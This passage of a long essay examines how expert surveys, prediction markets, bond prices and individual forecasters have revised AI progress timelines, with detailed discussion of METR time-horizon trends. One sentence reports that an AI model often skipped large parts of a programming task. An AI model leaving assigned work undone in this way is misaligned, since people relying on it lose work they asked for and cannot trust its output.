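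The wording of a question changed the answers more than a year of progress did. The 2023 dates for AI being able to do every task and every occupation were about 70 years apart, though the two sound like much the same achievement. Grace and colleagues also asked half of the respondents for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. On the question about every task, the first wording implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second within 34.

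AI Impacts used both wordings in each round, so the wording can't explain why the date moved between rounds. But the effect of the wording does suggest that many respondents had no settled view to revise. Alexander points out that many of these experts had built vision programs or robot arms and might never have thought about human-level AI in those terms. Someone who makes up a date on the spot can give a very different one a year later without considering any new evidence.

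The 2023 survey's forecasts can also be compared with linear projection. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At a steady pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Respondents gave a date 24 years away when asked directly when machines would be able to do every task. Their direct forecast was later than the linear projection even though 60% said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half. The later date may be reasonable, since machines can't do every task until the slowest areas reach human level, and those would take longer than the median area.

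### Dating past achievements to the future

All the surveys also asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. AI Impacts kept the 2016 tasks in later rounds even when AI had arguably done them. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals, and all three judges who assessed the milestones agreed that it played well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Respondents in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They expected it to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, although Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

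Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, and so concluded that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander tests this explanation with ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the 2022 survey closed. The judges ruled that it reached five more milestones, which respondents had put between four and ten years away. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so the right answer for all five was probably "now" even before ChatGPT came out.

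Alexander also counts nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that it reached later. None could have been late yet, because Alexander was writing in June 2023 and the earliest date that respondents gave for any milestone was 2024. Better evidence of error is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. With 32 sound forecasts, this should happen about three times.

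Between 2016 and 2022, experts' expected dates for most tasks moved later. By Alexander's figures, 27 of the 32 did, and the median change was three years. Grace and colleagues compared a smaller set of 18 tasks and found that 15 had later dates than in 2016. The three-year median is about halfway between keeping to the same date, which would mean no change, and always putting an achievement the same number of years away, which would move its date six years later.

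Alexander connects this to Platt's Law, a joke that advanced AI is always about thirty years away. A forecast that always stays the same distance away can be consistent with probability theory. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of mastering a task each year, regardless of what has happened so far, will always put the 50% point about six and a half years ahead. But this makes sense only if there was no new evidence in the meantime about how close AI was to mastering the task. That was defensible for folding laundry, but much less so for answering questions in writing, which language models did far better in 2022 than in 2016.

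These researchers moved many of their forecast dates later while AI was improving, so they did not make the usual mistake that critics describe. Revising upward after every release would have brought the dates closer.

In 2023 the direction changed. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in the same words in 2022 and 2023, respondents gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. That is a large change for tasks that were expected soon. A task expected in 2028 was six years away in 2022. If respondents in 2023 expected it in 2027, it was four years away, so the wait had fallen by a third. The expected wait for machines to do every task fell by a similar proportion, from 38 years to 24.

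AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its full title as "sooner than we thought", but the respondents still expected some achievements far too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years.

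### The same people asked again

When a survey asks the same people twice, a change in their forecasts can't come from a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included researchers from the 2016 round. These researchers came to expect slower progress, and their combined date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers who had not taken part before gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the survey reports for 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, which may account for some of the change. Still, the 2019 survey is the only one of these surveys to follow individual AI researchers from one round to the next.

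The LEAP panel moved the other way. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10.

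| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (roughly 40 people) raised it by more than one level, and 11% (roughly 29) lowered it by more than one. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in favour of raising would occur about one time in nine.

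The averages are stronger evidence that opinion shifted. If people's changes followed a bell curve, the 26% who moved by more than a level would imply a typical change of about 0.9 levels. Chance alone would then usually move the average for 264 people by only about 0.06 levels, but the actual average change was at least 0.20. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level also grew, from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

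This shows that the panel changed its mind, but not that it should have done so earlier. Everyone on the panel saw the same nine months of AI news. If that news was better than a sensible person would have expected, 264 sensible people would all have raised their forecasts. The panel's revisions therefore count as close to a single revision when testing whether experts habitually revise in the same direction.

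The superforecasters began 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below, so the experts' 2025 forecast would have helped to predict how the superforecasters revised. Under the general test for revisions, a number known beforehand shouldn't help to predict them. But the public began even further below the experts and hardly moved, so a group's gap from the experts did not predict revisions in general.

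### What LEAP's scenarios measured

Repeating a question is useful only if analysts interpret the answers correctly. Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In autumn 2025, critics objected to how the institute had presented the answers. It had reported them as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

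A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario might be 51% sure or 99% sure of that, and would answer "30%" in both cases. Suppose a panellist sees a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. The average of the possible shares, weighted by their chances, is 51%, which matches the probability, but the median and the most likely share are both 100%. An analyst who sees only the answer can't tell which of the three the panellist meant.

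The institute accepted the point. By early December 2025, it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to progress.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI doing about half of day-long freelance software jobs and robots making coffee in some homes. No option described less progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose the slow scenario, and that some people thought that scenario had already arrived. This is a reasonable defence of the question, but votes for slow progress may then combine very different expectations, and someone could lower their forecast a great deal without changing their answer.

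The correction doesn't affect the question about AI's impact in 2040, for which panellists gave probabilities. The scenario question could still be useful for studying revisions. If panellists report the average vote they expect, that number, like a probability, should not drift predictably.

### Metaculus's date for general AI

Metaculus has the longest-running forecast of when general AI will arrive. The easier of its two main questions requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. Alexander traces the forecast from 2020, when it stood at about 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, then drifted back up by about 15 years, "for approximately no reason" in his words. Around April 2022 it fell sharply, to roughly 2030.

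A Google paper that most people never saw seems to have triggered the second fall. In it, Google described PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power, and reported that performance was still improving with scale, as earlier research had predicted. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made a far greater impression on the public but hardly changed the forecast.

One of them defended the revision by saying that "even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty". They do, but results that forecasters had already thought likely could justify only a limited change. Another forecaster, one of the site's top hundred, thought the forecast had been badly out of line with progress before the results came out. If so, the fall was a late correction.

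Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave Alexander a third explanation. He had not forecast on the question for two years, and when he returned to it in April and May 2022, he had new arguments as well as new evidence. He wrote that striking events lead people to reconsider and talk to one another, so even revisions that come from long thought cluster around releases.

Since then, the forecast seems to have settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts on questions like those on Metaculus as falling from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025. That implies a date of about 2030, close to the 2022 forecast on the easier question. Forecasts on the harder question have not reacted consistently to new models, and moved later around nearly half of the major releases that Andrews and Farboodi examined.

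The Metaculus forecast is also an average over people who join and leave, and in 2023 the site gave more weight to those with better records, so the forecast can move even when no individual forecaster has changed their estimate. But a swing of about 20 years one way, 15 back and then nearly 20 again looks more like overreaction than the slow, repeated steps that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts.

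### What bond prices can reveal

Investors have money at stake and can trade every day, so their reactions should be harder to dismiss than survey answers. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 major AI releases. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so investors were paying more for these bonds.

A price reaction measures how investors' opinions changed, not what they were beforehand. If investors had fully expected a new model, its release would not move prices, however important the model was. So when prices don't move, investors may already expect AI to transform the economy, or they may never have considered it.

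The reason for a change is even harder to identify. Falling yields could mean that the releases disappointed investors, who saved more because great wealth seemed further off. They could also mean that investors were impressed, but saved more because they feared for their jobs, or expected AI to push down prices. Interest rates also respond to inflation figures and central bank announcements. Some of these will come in the same weeks as a release, and thirty dates may be too few to average out their effects.

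If yields do tend to fall around releases, the pattern is puzzling, because investors could profit by buying bonds before each expected release and selling them afterwards. On a ten-year bond, a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would earn a little under 1%. Once investors noticed this, they would buy earlier and the pattern should disappear. So either they were repeatedly surprised in the same direction, or they wanted extra return for a risk they bore around releases, or the pattern was partly luck. Only repeated surprise would resemble the habit that critics see in AI forecasters, and even then the surprises could have been about either faster or slower progress.

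### Solar power

The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts are a familiar example of repeated revision in one direction. For years, the agency's main projections showed yearly installations of solar panels levelling off or growing slowly. Installations then rose far above the projection, and the next edition started from the higher figure and flattened out again. A forecaster who stays anchored to the latest figure will keep revising upward like this while the quantity keeps growing.

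But the agency presented these numbers as scenarios, which are calculations of what would happen under stated assumptions, such as the policies governments had already adopted or announced. If governments later introduce more generous subsidies, the outcome can exceed the scenario even if the calculation was sound. A fair test would require rerunning each scenario with the policies governments actually chose. Policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because panel prices also fell quickly, and each scenario depends on an assumption about prices.

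Critics of AI forecasts can cite solar power as evidence that capable analysts can publish the same kind of underestimate many times, but not as evidence that AI forecasters do so. Anyone choosing a comparison today will think much more readily of a technology that progressed faster than projected than of hydrogen or carbon capture, where the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too much.

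### Applying the tests

The simplest test is whether revisions average zero. The AI Impacts surveys supply four revisions with published dates, two to the forecast for all tasks and two to the forecast for all occupations. Metaculus supplies three large ones up to 2022, the researchers questioned again in 2019 supply one, and LEAP's experts supply one. Six of these nine revisions were towards faster progress or greater impact, and three were the other way. Even if the revisions were independent, six or more would be towards faster progress or greater impact about a quarter of the time if both directions were equally likely.

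Nordhaus's test checks whether one revision predicts the next, so it needs pairs of consecutive revisions. These series contain four. The date for every task moved earlier twice in a row, although the first move was negligible. The date for every occupation moved later and then earlier, and the Metaculus forecast reversed direction twice. Only one pair in four moved in the same direction, which is the opposite of what the charge predicts, but distinguishing even a moderate correlation of 0.3 from zero would take at least 40 independent pairs.

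Both counts also treat the dates as mean forecasts, but the dates are medians or similar midpoints, which need not satisfy the rule. Augenblick and Rabin's method of comparing movement with uncertainty requires a series of probabilities for one fixed claim, such as that human-level AI will arrive by 2040.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes the shift towards earlier dates more seriously, because surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power all show it. It calls these methods independent, but although their techniques differ, the people who use them read the same papers, try the same models and know one another's forecasts. The largest change in the researchers' surveys came in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it moved the dates for both tasks and occupations. Counting that change once rather than twice leaves five revisions against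 three.

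## What individual forecasters changed, and why

Surveys can show which way opinion moved, but rarely why. A few forecasters publish dated numbers with reasons, which helps show whether a revision came from a new model, better reasoning or a changed measure, and whether they could have made it sooner. These forecasters follow AI closely and most already expected fast progress, so their records can illustrate how revisions happen but not how common any mistake is. Their explanations also depend on memory. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, traced his forecasts back to 2021 in the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), but he had forgotten exactly why he moved them twice in 2024.

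### Dismissing models until they became useful

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, looks back at talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021. He thought language models were fun toys with no practical use, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM didn't change his mind. When PaLM explained jokes, he wanted to know when it would do something useful. He changed his mind after language models had become useful in his own work, rather than raising his forecast after each release.

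AI's usefulness to one expert behaves like a benchmark that is still too hard for it, so Carlini could have revised his forecast sooner by looking at how much each model improved on the last. He gave no probabilities at the time, so nobody can say how large his error was.

Around 2021, Carlini was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next piece of text would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. Models soon did better than that. He now advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it. This would stop people from dismissing a test after a machine passes it, but someone who follows the advice could still wait for a release before revising their view. To avoid that, they would also need to say how likely a model is to cross the limit, and by when.

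In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini thought language models might outperform experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He expected something in between. He still suspected some obstacle would end the exponential growth, but had no idea what it would be.

A month earlier, Carlini (2025) had analysed his readers' answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He had asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the result. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Some readers didn't expect AI to beat even half of the human contestants, though he thought OpenAI's o1 could probably already do so when they answered. But he found overconfidence both in people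 who expected AI to put everyone out of work and in people who thought it would never be useful.

### Extrapolating exponentially and still guessing low

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low even though she assumed exponential growth. In mid-January, the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

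In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, by then at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her January forecast had been much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

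The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, because the bottom of its interval was barely above the previous model's horizon. Cotra relied more on the individual results. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

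The original forecast depended heavily on which doubling rate it assumed would continue. Many analysts now think the horizon has doubled every four months since 2024. At that rate, it would have grown from Opus 4.5's level to about 46 hours in the 13 months from that model's release to the end of 2026, which is less than half of Cotra's new guess. To go from 12 hours in February to 100 in December, the horizon would have to double about every three and a quarter months.

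Cotra expects such fast growth because people can divide very long projects into shorter ones. Several workers can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a year-long software project may consist largely of tasks that take a few weeks each. AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore be able to keep going on much larger projects, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because planning the division is hard. The argument didn't depend on a new AI model, so she could have used it in January to justify a wider range.

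Cotra's January range was wider than its percentiles suggest. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to those percentiles, would give only about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. But she also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, which would almost certainly require a horizon that long, so her implied probability was closer to 10%. By the 1/x limit, a sound forecaster has at most a 20% chance of seeing a 10% probability rise to 50%, so such a rise is unusual but not alarming.

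Cotra's earlier forecasts erred in both directions, so they don't show a habit of guessing low. Planned Obsolescence reports that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. Like most of the AI Digest's respondents, she guessed far too low on AI companies' revenue. She felt that in previous years she had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated practical use, but she had no written predictions to check.

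In January 2026 Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence reports, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably write a passable visual novel. Cotra thought it had also met her forecast about a publishable mathematics paper in spirit, though perhaps not in the quality of the writing. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

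She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied five successes by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, so the actual count of four was only one more than expected. She chose not to automatically raise her estimates for extreme outcomes, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. She still thought AI might begin improving itself explosively before the end of 2026.

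### Lowering a forecast and raising it again

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August he lowered this to 15%, and lowered his estimate for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt lowered these forecasts even though progress was faster than usual. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But he had thought there was a good chance that horizons would reach eight hours by August as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. If seeing that jump would have raised his forecast, he had to lower it when the jump didn't happen. He expected future doublings to take about 170 days, but reliable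 month-long work by the start of 2028 would require one every 96 days.

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate to just under 30%, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He now asked about the end of 2028, effectively the same deadline as before. A footnote gives the more exact figure as perhaps 26%, close to his estimate from 15 months earlier, so this increase roughly reversed his previous reduction.

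New models caused much of the second revision. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did better than Greenblatt expected. He updated little on this, because some models will always beat expectations, but then Opus 4.6 also beat his. He also ran experiments with software he had written to coordinate AI agents. On each of two large programming projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a hard AI research problem, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress.

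Greenblatt also identified an error in his reasoning. He had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about twenty times as long. He knew that easy checking helps companies train a model, but he hadn't properly allowed for how it also helps the model during the work, when it can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes. He could have worked that out before the new models appeared, though measuring the effect required models good enough to finish large projects. Even Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task until he found ways around the problem.

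Greenblatt changed some of his views without any news to prompt him. He warns that his guesses are unstable and says he moved towards expecting slower progress after thinking about them for another week. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he placed himself between two other forecasters, then looked at his own numbers and found he was close to one of them. In April, his median date for AI contributing more to AI research than all human researchers do was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's.

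### Revising the model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, have unusually long forecasting records. The table gives the year by which each saw a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

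| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

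The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two come from his Metaculus answers about the year 2040, and his third was originally a forecast of when humanity would pass a "point of no return". Lifland's July 2022 change was clearly a response to results, since he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier for several years, then later (Kokotajlo from February 2025 and Lifland from July), then earlier again in 2026. In 10 of the 14 pairs of consecutive changes in the table, both changes go in the same direction. If each pair were equally likely to match or differ, 10 or more would match about one time in eleven. This pattern resembles the slow adjustment that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts, but the evidence is weak because the two men worked together and the dates are medians.

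The best-known revision came at the end of 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old calculation had. Several newspapers reported this as a change in the group's own forecast, comparing the most likely year in the old scenario with the new model's output. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the most likely year had changed much less.

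Most of the shift in the model came from corrections to its method. Using Lifland's assumptions, the group divided a five-year delay as follows:

- about two years from a smaller boost to research from AI before it fully automates coding;
- about one year from slower growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need;
- about one year from new estimates of other inputs, including the growth of time horizons.

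The old model assumed that improvements in software would never get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. Both faults were present in April 2025, so the group could have corrected them without waiting for a new AI system. Outside critics, including a blogger called titotal, found some of the model's problems that year. Lifland had partly allowed for such errors by adding more than a year to the old model's date.

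In December 2025 Kokotajlo predicted his own next revision. He wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and that he expected to move that way when he returned to the question in one to three months, but he left his median where it was, partly out of caution. This isn't strictly inconsistent, because medians needn't satisfy conservation of expected evidence. But if he expected the average of his later forecasts to be earlier, he should have moved his mean forecast immediately.

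He did move his forecast earlier. By April 2026, his median for automated coding had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They define this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

New models were one reason, but METR had also revised its measure, and the new version showed faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Opus 4.6, he also decided that automated coding would require an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. In December, he had already considered the faster growth since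 2024, but suspected that it came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain.

The group's next update, in mid-2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again and relied less on time horizons. AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

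Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because this method agreed with calculations from time horizons and revenue. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The mid-2026 forecasts also assume that only technical limits slow AI down. This assumption wasn't stated clearly in the earlier ones, so part of any change may come from a change in the question.

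### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that leading companies would be worth $500 billion two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, about a third of the predicted pace.

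| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13.

The overall figure depends heavily on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each category equal weight because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The score for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. METR's results were growing at 66% of the pace shown in the forecast's original graph, which contained an error. They were slightly ahead of a corrected curve.

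*AI 2027* scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. The scenario came out before a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In replies to readers, the group said that AI's contribution had grown significantly during 2025 and the grade was arguably too harsh.

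By mid-2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in the questions, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed by a wide margin. The group also acknowledged that public concern about AI had grown less than predicted, and that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

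The authors graded themselves, but they published the individual predictions and admitted the faulty graph, so others can check their work. A pace below 100% means that AI improved more slowly than in the scenario, which is the opposite of the error critics describe. It doesn't mean that progress was slower than the authors expected, because both had medians later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

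### Several forecasters, one set of releases

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also changed the minds of people who don't publish detailed forecasts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, Karpathy compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin had just finished researching a piece on why people were expecting slower progress, and he now says it may be the worst-timed thing he has published.

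Wiblin thinks he and others should have been less surprised, because a combined index of about 40 benchmarks had been rising faster since September 2024. He suggests that steady improvement made agents suddenly useful once they made few enough mistakes that giving them a task was quicker than doing it oneself. Karpathy could have seen from the index that agents were improving, but not when they would become reliable enough to save him time on his own work.

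The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, and used one of Greenblatt's estimates in his mid-2026 forecast. Lifland thinks Cotra's earlier change of mind may have affected his own. All four moved towards faster progress in early 2026, after seeing the same models and many of the same METR results, so their revisions are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to four.

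## How well trend extrapolation has predicted AI progress

The usual advice to forecasters whose predictions keep coming out too low is to measure the growth rate and assume it will continue. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all relied heavily on METR's time-horizon trend and still had to revise their forecasts. But a simple rule can do well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that continued the current trend. How well this rule works for AI depends on the years and units a forecaster chooses, and on whether the question is about test results or real work.

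### METR's trend

Once METR has estimated the 50% horizon of each record-setting system, it fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log h = a + b × d

Here h is the horizon, d is the system's release date, and a and b are fitted numbers. The horizon doubles every (log 2)/b days. In 2025, METR compared this exponential curve with a straight line in hours and with a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. METR reported that the exponential fitted much better than either.

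In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trends. The last column of the table extends each new trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged set.

| Period measured | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set | Horizon ten months after Opus 4.5 |
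|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 16 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 27 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 58 hours |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about ten months after Opus 4.5. Citing METR's November update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result lies between the two forecasts from recent data and is two and a half times the forecast from the full record. So extrapolation worked fairly well from the last two or three years of data but badly from the longest series, which would normally seem the safer choice.

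Nobody could have been sure of this in January. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* concluded from the new figures that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3 times. Like Kokotajlo, its author doubted that companies could keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. According to Faisal, the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. Growth may still slow in 2027.

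In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or roughly two more doublings from 40 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach tasks of that length in the spring of 2027, three years earlier than predicted.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The systems hadn't changed, but lower early points and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

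Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which is another reason to doubt the fast growth of 2024. The horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Much of that tenfold gain was between 6 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If this were the main cause of the fast growth, the horizon should have grown more slowly after it passed 30 minutes, but METR's later results show no such slowdown.

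### Why the latest horizons are so uncertain

METR can estimate a system's horizon well only if it has many tasks that the system sometimes fails. By early 2026, the best systems were succeeding at most of METR's longest tasks, so small choices in the analysis began to change the estimates a lot. METR (2026) showed this by reanalysing Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
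|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | about 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

The third row shows a shorter 50% horizon despite a better record. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitted curve can allow for this only by falling more gradually as tasks get longer. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubles to over 2 hours.

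Leaving out the public tasks has such a large effect because they include a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these problems. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can sway the result.

The task lengths are themselves rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be among them. This probably inflates the horizons of the best systems. However, METR ignores people's failed attempts when it averages their times, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them lengthens horizons by 28–47%.

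This matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because if the horizon doubles every four months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a forecast date by only four months. An error that affects only the newest systems would be more serious, because it changes the slope of the line as well as its height. METR's November update added much longer tasks to deal with the shortage, but according to Faisal, the human times for most of them are again estimates.

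### Schrittwieser's predictions

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, argued for extrapolation in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He complained that people saw current systems make mistakes and concluded that AI would never do the work as well as a person. He compared them to those who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were small but growing exponentially. He then made three predictions:

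- by the middle of 2026, AI would be able to work on its own for a full eight-hour day;
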